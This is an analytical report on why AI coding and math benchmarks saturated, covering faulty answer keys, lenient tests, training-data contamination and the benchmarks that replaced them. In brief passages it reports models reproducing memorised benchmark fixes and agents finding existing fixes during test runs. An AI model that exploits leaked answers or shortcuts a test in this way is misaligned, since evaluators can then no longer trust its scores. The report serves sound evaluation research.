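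Across 127 runs of several models, 165 of 290 FrontierMath problems (57%) were solved at least once. Extrapolating from these runs, Epoch AI estimated that existing models would level off below 70% however many times it ran them. It attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors in the benchmark and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for those models.

The 2026 audit found no errors in 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Models had solved the same share by October 2025. If faulty problems are impossible to get right, the best possible score on version 1 was about 57%, and models had already solved almost every sound problem in these tiers. The spring 2026 record of about 50% is consistent with that limit.

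Other results from the October analysis are also consistent with wrong answer keys. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it never solved any of them. Different models also tended to solve the same problems. Epoch AI took this to mean that the models had similar skills, but the overlap could also arise if they all failed the same broken problems.

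The exact match is still probably a coincidence. Models had solved a larger share of Tier 1 than of Tier 3. Unless the errors were concentrated in the higher tiers, models must have solved some faulty problems in Tier 1 and failed some sound ones in Tier 3, and the two counts happened to balance. Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than the rest, which is evidence against such a concentration. Its results also show that difficulty mattered, since about 60% of its problems were sound but models had solved only nine of the 48 by October 2025, and 20 by the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

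Some of the errors may also have been harmless. The earlier figure of one-third for fatal errors is a better guide to how many problems were impossible, and it gives about 97 of the 290. If models had solved none of those 97, the impossible problems made up roughly three-quarters of the 125 unsolved ones, so most of the problems that looked too hard for AI in October 2025 were probably broken. Only about 28 sound problems would then have remained unsolved, compared with the 96 implied by Epoch AI's assumed error rate of 10%.

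#### How much did the corrections raise scores?

Scores on Tier 4 rose sharply between the two versions. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% (19 of 48 problems) on version 1 in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that the standard GPT-5.5 scored about 75% (31 of 41) on version 2. The standard edition should be no stronger than Pro, so a better model is unlikely to explain the rise.

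The corrections can explain most of the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro's score of about 40% on version 1 and the 75% score after the corrections. Of the 48 scored problems in version 1, between 29 and 31 had no errors. If all 19 of GPT-5.5 Pro's correct answers were on those problems, it solved about 63% of them. The remaining 12-point gap is about one standard error on tests this short.

The same division gives a rough correction for Tiers 1 to 3. The table shows what models might have scored on version 1 without the problems that were impossible to pass. Epoch AI has not published these estimates. The middle column assumes that a third of the problems were impossible, and the last column assumes that every problem with an error was impossible.

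| Model | Reported score | Estimate with a third impossible | Estimate with 43% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 10% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 29% | 44% | 51% |
| Best model, December 2025 | 40.7% | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, spring 2026 | 50% | 75% | 87% |

On either assumption, models passed 50% by December 2025, several months before the reported scores did. The jump from 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro to 87% for Claude Fable 5 shrinks to 12 points or disappears. Faulty problems had flattened the curve in 2025, and correcting them all at once made much of the missing progress appear in June 2026. Epoch AI's projection of 70% for the first half of 2026 now looks too low, if anything, even for the models tested on version 1.

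### Fixes that pass the tests but fail review

Lenient grading distorts a curve in the opposite direction. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR had four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks, without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

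Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough to merge, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A merge rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. The merge rate was 24 points lower after the adjustment (standard error 2.7 points) and 35 points lower without it. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

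Only some of these rejections are evidence of false progress. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, which the tests should have caught. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench does not ask models to follow. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures but more patches that fell short only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved patch quality.

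The study put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The study was also lenient, because it asked maintainers to overlook missing tests. The maintainers had no automatic checks to run and may have recognised some of the human fixes.

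The gap between automatic test results and maintainers' decisions matters most to anyone who reads a SWE-bench score as the share of real issues a model can resolve. Using the benchmark's time estimates, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

The evidence that lenient tests made progress look faster is weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. METR tested no model from the later climb above 81%, so the gap may have changed since.

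METR's estimate of how often Verified's tests reject good work is lower than OpenAI's, but the two may be compatible. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they judged the tests wrong on only one task. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, and OpenAI found faults in 16% of the benchmark. METR also did not choose the patches at random, and none came from Pylint or SymPy, the source of OpenAI's two examples. Its models were weaker on average than those at the plateau, so more of their failures would have been genuine.

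### Reporting a second score

Checking a benchmark has become easier because models can do much of the work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of agents that checks tasks one at a time for hidden dependencies, gaps in the instructions and unreliable grading. In 74% of cases on SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' labels matched the type of fault that OpenAI's agents had identified. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, a programme that publishes its judgements of benchmark quality.

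Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. For Verified, that subset could be the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no fault. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on all 500 tasks, so its score on those 418 could be anywhere from 77% to 97%. A second score would have shown in November 2025 whether the plateau came from the models or from the tests. Claude Opus 5's possible range is only 95% to 100%, so a second score would now add much less.

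## Whether public tasks and leaked answers shortened their lives

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of contamination as well as faulty tests. Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data. Every SWE-bench task comes from a public bug report with a public fix, whereas almost all of FrontierMath's problems are private. If leaked answers were the main reason benchmarks saturate, FrontierMath should have lasted much longer than SWE-bench.

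Brand and Denain rated SWE-bench Verified's contamination risk as high in 2025. Half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, nearly half come from the web framework Django, and anyone can download collections of GitHub issues and pull requests to train on. Outsiders can rarely search a leading model's training data, but a search of the data used to train StarCoder, an open-source programming model, found 10.6% of Verified's tasks (cited in Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, 2025).

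### What OpenAI's probe showed

In February 2026 OpenAI tested what Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and its own GPT-5.2 remembered of SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, human-written fix and hidden tests, and had it question each model for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. After every turn, another model judged how much new detail the answer gave about the task and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published.

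All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a Django issue about an unnecessary database query when the username is missing. It wrote the exact condition from the human fix, including a check for a missing password, which the fragment did not mention. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, produced details of the issue and the corrected rule for valid usernames.

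The example from Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the human fix deleted those lines, so they were in the code every model sees during the test. GPT-5 had also mentioned in its question what the fix was meant to stop. Opus 4.5 had clearly memorised some of Astropy's source code, but it could have answered without having seen the fix.

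The probe is good evidence that the models were trained on some of the benchmark's material. OpenAI published examples but did not say what share of tasks each model had memorized or how many points that added. Memorizing a fix raises a model's score only on tasks it would otherwise have failed.

OpenAI's best evidence that exposure affected scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had probably added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. Exposure could have added at most this much on those tasks, since the model may have guessed some of the missing details, but exposure may also have helped on others.

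### Finding the faulty file without the code

A model that has never seen a project should struggle to name the file containing a bug from the bug report alone. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the issue text, and asked for the file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified:

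| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues that don't reveal the file |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

Liang and colleagues take the drop from Verified to other SWE-bench tasks as a sign that models had memorised specifically the Verified tasks. But OpenAI's reviewers had selected those tasks partly for clear descriptions, which also make the file easier to guess. The drop from other SWE-bench tasks to newer issues is better evidence of exposure, because neither group was screened that way. This second drop is 10 points overall and 13 on issues that don't reveal the file. Some of it could still come from changes to the projects, since a model can't have learned the name of a file that programmers added after its training.

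Liang and colleagues also removed the functions that needed fixing and asked models to write them again. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences that Claude Opus 4 wrote matched the human fix, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. In another test, models saw only the lines before each change. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, up from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later models may therefore remember more, but they may also be better at guessing short fixes. This test had no newer tasks for comparison.

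Prathifkumar and colleagues found a much larger gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given only the issue text, the two models named every file in the human fix for 63–65% of Verified tasks, but for only 8–19% of issues in two sets from 2025 and 12% of issues from five other Python projects.

Much of that gap probably comes from the number of files in each fix. On Verified, the models named at least one correct file for 71–73% of tasks, only slightly more often than they named every correct file, so most of these fixes probably involve a single file. On the other five projects, they named at least one correct file for 43–45% of issues, nearly four times as often as they named every correct file. Naming at least one correct file is the fairer measure, and the models did so about 1.6 times as often on Verified as on the 2025 issues.

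When Prathifkumar and colleagues also gave the models a list of the project's files, the gap in naming at least one file disappeared for the January 2025 issues. The models found one for 82–84% of Verified tasks and 82–87% of those issues. The models' advantage on Verified therefore seems to come largely from knowing how the projects' files are organised, and less from remembering individual fixes.

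### Disguising familiar code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closest to measuring the effect in points. They first showed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and had human experts check whether the model supplied details it had not yet seen. Every model tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

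Those shares limit how much memorization can add to a score. If a model has memorized a share *e* of the tasks and would solve a share *p* of those anyway, memorization can raise its score by at most *e*(1 − *p*). For a model that has memorized 65% of the tasks, the limit is 13 percentage points if it would solve 80% of those anyway, and about three points if it would solve 95%.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the bug without changing their behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. A program restored the original names before grading.

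| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its drop on all 500 may be smaller. Renaming caused most of the drop. By itself, it lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issues lowered them by two points at most.

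However, misleading names could make the code harder for anyone to follow. `LedgerSuite`, unlike `QuerySet`, doesn't suggest what the class does. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini, and the model scored 17.3% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. This supports their view that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder. But a proportional drop as large as the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it.

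A model can also know a project well without having seen the answer. In one Django task, the model wrote the same fix with and without the disguise, but took 217 actions with it and 37 without. A programmer who knows Django well would have a similar advantage over one who doesn't. The loss of 6 to 14 points therefore combines the effects of memory of the fixes, general knowledge of the projects and any confusion the new names caused. It could still understate how much the model remembers of the fixes, because a model may recognise a bug under different names.

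### Scores on newer tasks

A model cannot have trained on a bug fix written after its training ended, so two groups have built benchmarks that keep adding recent issues. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,319 issues from 93 projects, all from January 2024 or later. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compared models on Verified and on issues from March and April 2025. Each group used one scaffold for both sets of tasks.

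| Model | Verified | Newer tasks | Source of newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% | SWE-bench-Live |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | SWE-rebench |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | SWE-rebench |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | SWE-rebench |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | SWE-rebench |

The strongest models scored about half as well on the newer tasks as on Verified. Part of the reason may be that Verified's creators screened out unclear issues and unfair tests by hand, while both newer benchmarks rely on automatic checks. That screening had roughly doubled GPT-4o's score when OpenAI introduced Verified, so the lack of it could explain a gap this large even without contamination. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

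The newer fixes are also larger. In SWE-bench-Live, the average human fix changes 103 lines in 3.3 files, though the median is 24 lines. About nine in ten Verified tasks fall into two groups whose fixes average 5 and 14 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fixes changed fewer than five lines in a single file, slightly more than its score on Verified. It solved fewer than 10% of the tasks whose fixes changed more than 100 lines.

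Two further results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that exposure had a modest effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23.0% of the newer tasks from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.9% of those from other projects. It did only about four points better on the familiar projects, although they were larger and so probably harder to work in. Its success rate also showed no clear trend across tasks from early 2024 to early 2025. Prathifkumar and colleagues put the model's training cutoff at November 2024, so it could have seen many of the earlier fixes but not the latest ones. But those earlier fixes had been online for much less time than most of Verified's and may have appeared less often in its training data.

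Earlier comparisons by date also found no sign of an advantage on older tasks. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), the original SWE-bench paper reported that difficulty was unrelated to the date of the fix. In *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a version with visual JavaScript tasks, GPT-4o solved 47.1% of tasks dated after its training cutoff and 27.6% of earlier ones, adjusted for the mix of projects. This is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with there being only 17 later tasks.

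Scores on new tasks have also risen quickly. GPT-4.1 led the first SWE-rebench comparison with 26.7% on issues from March and April 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 64.4% on the SWE-rebench leaderboard's 57 issues from February 2026. Easier conditions explain part of that rise. In February the maintainers removed the limit on steps and, for some tasks, began giving models the names of functions that the tests call. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% on January's tasks to 58.5% on February's. Even if the changes in tasks and conditions also added 21 points to GPT-5.2's score, a rise of about 17 points in ten months remains. Leaked fixes can't explain it, because GPT-5.2 came out two months before the February issues.

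Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on the 57 February tasks, with a standard error of about six points. That is about 15 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap partly reflects differences in difficulty and scaffold. Agents have also sometimes found an existing fix during a run, which evaluators now block.

### FrontierMath and the problems OpenAI could see

Solutions to FrontierMath's scored problems are not on the public web, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has some of them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 scored problems in version 1 of Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 as a private held-out set. It lets models search the web during the test because looking up mathematics papers is a legitimate part of solving the problems.

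If access to the problems had raised OpenAI's scores, its models should have done better on the 28 problems it had access to than on the held-out set. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 problems (11%) and five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) in two runs combined. A split this favourable to the held-out set would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so it doesn't show that the held-out problems were easier, but it does make a large benefit from access unlikely.

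By September 2026, the scores left almost no room for such a benefit. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in version 2. Epoch AI had dropped seven problems, so at least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems must remain. Astra therefore solved at least 12 held-out problems, assuming Epoch AI has kept them private.

Developers without OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems also achieved high scores. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one fewer problem than GPT-5 Pro. Google's AI co-mathematician later solved 23 of 48 problems in a blind test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2. OpenAI could still have used the problems it had to decide what kinds of mathematics to train on, but its rivals made similar progress without them.

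Scores on FrontierMath also rose faster than scores on Verified while both were in use. Between autumn 2024 and September 2026, the best score on Verified rose from 49% to 97%, while the best on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 rose from under 2% to 94%. Epoch AI's corrections contributed to FrontierMath's rise, and models may have improved faster at mathematics than at programming. Still, keeping the problems private did not make FrontierMath last long, which fits Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private and public benchmarks were about equally saturated.

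### How many months exposure could explain

Exposure to the tasks and their fixes cannot account for most of the rise in SWE-bench scores, because both were already public when Claude 2 solved only 1.96% of the full set in 2023. OpenAI argued more narrowly that further gains on Verified would increasingly reflect exposure. Anthropic's analysis of the April 2026 jump counts against this, because Claude Mythos Preview kept a wide lead over Opus 4.6 after Anthropic excluded tasks whose fixes the models might have memorised. However, such a filter can miss cases where a model remembers the idea behind a fix but writes it differently.

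The losses that Chen and colleagues measured give a rough upper estimate of how much exposure shortened SWE-bench's life. If exposure added between 6 and 14 points to every recent score on Verified, then without those points the record would have passed 80% in April or June 2026 instead of November 2025. SWE-bench would have taken 30 to 32 months to reach that mark instead of 25.

The true delay is probably shorter, because those losses partly reflect general knowledge of the projects and because DeepSeek V4 Flash, the highest-scoring model in the study, lost the fewest points. The effect on the 90% mark is harder to estimate. With 6 points removed, Claude Opus 5 would have barely reached 90% in July 2026, three months after Mythos Preview did. With 14 removed, no model would have reached it by September.

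## How fast the replacement benchmarks are rising

Newer benchmarks changed the features that seemed to let models master the old ones. Some have longer tasks, some grade more strictly, and some use problems that nobody had solved. If task length mainly delays saturation, scores on longer tasks should start low and then climb as fast as they did on the old benchmarks. If easy grading speeds the climb, stricter grading should slow it.

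| Benchmark | Main change | Released | First best score | Later best score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer tasks | September 2025 | 23.3% | 89.9%, September 2026 | 12 |
| OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks | Longer tasks | June 2026 | 20.6% | 44.3%, by December 2026 | 5 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial scores | Longer tasks | June 2026 | 54.8% | 77.7%, by December 2026 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harder tasks | By early September 2026 | 57.9% | 70.6%, September 2026 | 1 |
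| FrontierCode 2.0 | Stricter grading | October 2026 | 45.5% | 49.1%, November 2026 | Under 1 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, solved by anyone | No known answer | September 2026 | 0 of 68 in August | 17 of 68, October 2026 | Under 3 |

### Longer tasks

#### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has the same format as SWE-bench Verified but requires larger code changes. When Pro was released, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of its public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 23.1%, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of the company that built it. Most leading models were then scoring above 70% on Verified.

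Scores more than doubled within three months. AI Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 52% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December. Some of that rise probably came from better scaffolds. The first scores came from one standard scaffold. In a later comparison by the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's own coding tool than in a plain one.

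Progress then almost stopped, with GPT-5.4 scoring 57.7% in March 2026, only about two points above GPT-5.2. But Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8% in April, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% in June, according to R&D World.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified paused and jumped in the same months as scores on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had blamed the Verified pause on faulty tests and leaked solutions, but Pro scores paused at around 55%, when models still had plenty of sound tasks left to solve. The pause was therefore probably caused by something common to both benchmarks, such as the models themselves, rather than by a ceiling specific to Verified.

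Morph (2026), a coding-tool vendor's blog, lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). That is about 657 of the 731 tasks, roughly 100 more than a model could pass if the faults OpenAI's audit found really blocked correct work. The best score on Scale's standard scaffold in November was only 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. But GPT-5.4, a model from March, was second, so Scale had probably not tested the strongest newer models.

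SWE-bench Pro's longer tasks held scores back for less time as models improved. Scores passed 33% on SWE-bench Verified more than a year before they did on Pro. The gap was under seven months at 80% and between five and six months at about 90%.

#### OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 office and web workflows, such as submitting a reimbursement claim or filling in a student visa form. People take a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with 112 seconds on the original OSWorld. An agent makes about 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

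In *OSWorld 2.0*, Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, describes 31 websites that run on the testers' own machines. These make the new tasks less dependent on live sites.

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The binary score, which Epoch AI reports, is the share of tasks in which a model passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with about 27 weighted checkpoints per task. At release, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 20.6% binary and 54.8% partial. By early December, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 44.3% binary and 77.7% partial.

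A second entry for Opus 5 with the same settings has only 31.4% and 68.3%. The leaderboard does not explain the difference. The higher entry may leave out some tasks, because its 44.33% matches 43 out of 97 tasks but no whole number out of 108. The benchmark has also had two releases with different tasks and grading.

Steel.dev lists further reasons not to mix scores. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial score on a subset that works offline. Anthropic reported 77.9% partial and 41.7% binary for Claude Fable 5.1 after modifying some tasks and their grading. Comparing these partial scores with the original OSWorld's 90% would make the two benchmarks look almost equally close to saturation.

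If finished tasks count as 100%, the two scores imply that Opus 4.8 passed an average of 43% of the weighted checkpoints on the tasks it failed. Opus 5, which completes more tasks, passed between 54% and 60% on the ones it failed, depending on the entry.

Allowing more steps helps only some models. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 4.6% with 150 steps to 13.9% with 500.

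The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are about 50 times as long as those in the original, so at METR's rate of progress, its scores should have lagged the original's by about two years. Scores on the original reached 44% in July 2025. If the higher entry for Opus 5 is sound, scores on OSWorld 2.0 reached the same level at most 16 months later.

#### Terminal-Bench and MirrorCode

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and its maintainers have replaced it even faster. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 in June 2026, which left little room for improvement. The same model scored 34.1% on version 3.0, according to Snorkel AI's site, and 44.5% on version 4.0, according to a table OpenAI published on 3 September. GPT-6 Astra led that table with 57.9%.

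Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reported 70.6% on version 4.0, up from 10.3% for Sonnet 5. Snorkel AI lists Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8%, three points behind Opus 5.5. Anthropic's higher figure may partly reflect a more favourable set-up. By December, version 4.1 was already in use, with a best score of 71.2%.

In MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild a program using its documentation and a working copy, but not its source code. The model can run the copy on any number of inputs to check exactly what its own version should do.

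The programs range from simple file utilities to Pkl, Apple's programming language, which has roughly 100,000 lines of code. In an interview with Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said the largest program that models could definitely rebuild before the benchmark's release has about 16,000 lines and converts Markdown text into web pages. He guessed that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, but nobody has timed it.

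Models had not finished the hardest tasks with budgets of up to about a billion tokens. Adamczewski's best guess was that they would with a larger budget. The same design could in principle extend to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. MirrorCode's early results fit the grading explanation better than the length explanation, because models that could check every output completed tasks that seemed to take people weeks.

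### Stricter grading

Code that passes its tests is often not good enough for a project's maintainers to accept, so Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark scores whether they would merge it. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and therefore has a commercial interest in which weaknesses a benchmark shows.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They gave each task a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blocking, so a patch that fails any of them scores zero.

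Many criteria cover things the instructions leave out. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model should find and fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the model must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for studying networks. That prompt specifies which features to leave out, how the result will be tested and how fast it must run (at least 5,000 times as fast as the original).

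Cognition also tried to avoid the faults of tests copied from pull requests. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Compared with version 1.1, the new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Version 2.0 therefore has longer tasks as well as stricter grading, so a lower score on it can't be attributed to the grading alone.

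The new version separates models much better. The eight models Cognition compared scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but were spread over 28 points on version 2.0. SWE-2, presumably Cognition's own model, fell from third to sixth, so the revision does not seem to have favoured it.

Opus 5.5 led at the launch with 45.5%. Thirteen days later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Two scores so close together are not enough to estimate how fast the benchmark will saturate.

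Senior SWE-bench gives a cleaner view of what stricter grading does, because it scores the same attempts in two ways. The basic score leaves out design preferences and the verdict of a "taste judge", while the "tasteful" score includes both. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results from July:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
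| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

Stricter grading lowered the scores and changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 was first on the basic score but last on the stricter one, so passing the basic tests was a poor guide to whether a model's code met the higher standard.

It is harder to tell whether stricter grading also slows progress. Fable 5, from June, and Opus 5.5, from September, both have scores on four of the coding benchmarks. The last column shows how much the odds of success rose between the two models, a measure that accounts for the benchmarks' different starting scores.

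| Benchmark | Grading | Fable 5 | Opus 5.5 | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests | 44.5% | 64.8% | 2.3 times |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tests | 80.0% | 89.9% | 2.2 times |
| Senior SWE-bench | Tests and taste | 29.1% | 39.3% | 1.6 times |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Mergeability | 53.5% | 54.6% | 1.05 times |

The gains were smaller on the two benchmarks with stricter grading. That would be expected if developers train models mainly on tasks that tests can grade, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the scores come from different testers. An earlier pair gives the opposite impression. According to CodingFleet, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode's Diamond subset in June, more than double Opus 4.8's 13.4%.

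Better instructions may also close some of the gap. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1, it told the model to follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Astra scored 53.3%, about the same as Fable 5, but OpenAI published no score without those instructions.

### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems consists of unsolved math problems whose solutions are easy to grade. Mathematicians may not know whether an object with certain properties exists, but a program can check whether a proposed object has those properties. Each contributor writes a program that checks proposed solutions. AI solved the first problem in March 2026.

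In the interview with Epoch AI, Greg Burnham said the bottleneck is thinking of suitable problems, which must be interesting, unsolved and checkable by a program. He treats each solution as a case study because the problems differ too much for a percentage to be very informative.

FrontierMath Erdős can include a wider range of questions because it accepts proofs. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that looked especially difficult and interesting. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

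Epoch AI starts from a trusted Lean statement of each problem, which the model may prove or disprove. A program, Comparator, then compiles the trusted statement and the model's submission in isolation. It checks that the submission proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through Lean's core checker. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, and a model can't get credit by guessing a pattern, as it could on the original FrontierMath.

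Translating a problem into Lean can still introduce mistakes. The statements for 50 of the 68 problems came from Google DeepMind's library. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

On FrontierMath Erdős, each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models had solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. These attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

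By 29 October, 17 of the problems had been solved. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A quarter of the set had thus been solved within three months, but this figure is not comparable with Astra's 3% because it counts solutions found with any budget or method, including any by people.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems in the same month, although programs grade both. A reliable grader is therefore not enough for quick success. Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional correct attempt to reward, and Astra had tried most of the unsolved problems two to five times without success.

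Having to write in Lean also lowers the scores. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to build up a known result that Lean's library lacked. Some models may find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

### Burnham's four features

In May 2026 Burnham argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that the usual design for reasoning benchmarks was obsolete. These benchmarks used short, text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts could do better than AI. He advised designers to drop at least one of these features. He thought each kind of benchmark this would produce was far from saturated, though more expensive.

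Giving up text has so far protected benchmarks least against saturation. Burnham suggested that the ARC-AGI puzzles arguably take this approach. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. The set-ups differed because OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run. In Burnham's own example, models had to match each labelled part of a piece of flat-pack furniture to the manual step that first used it. The best model scored about 40%.

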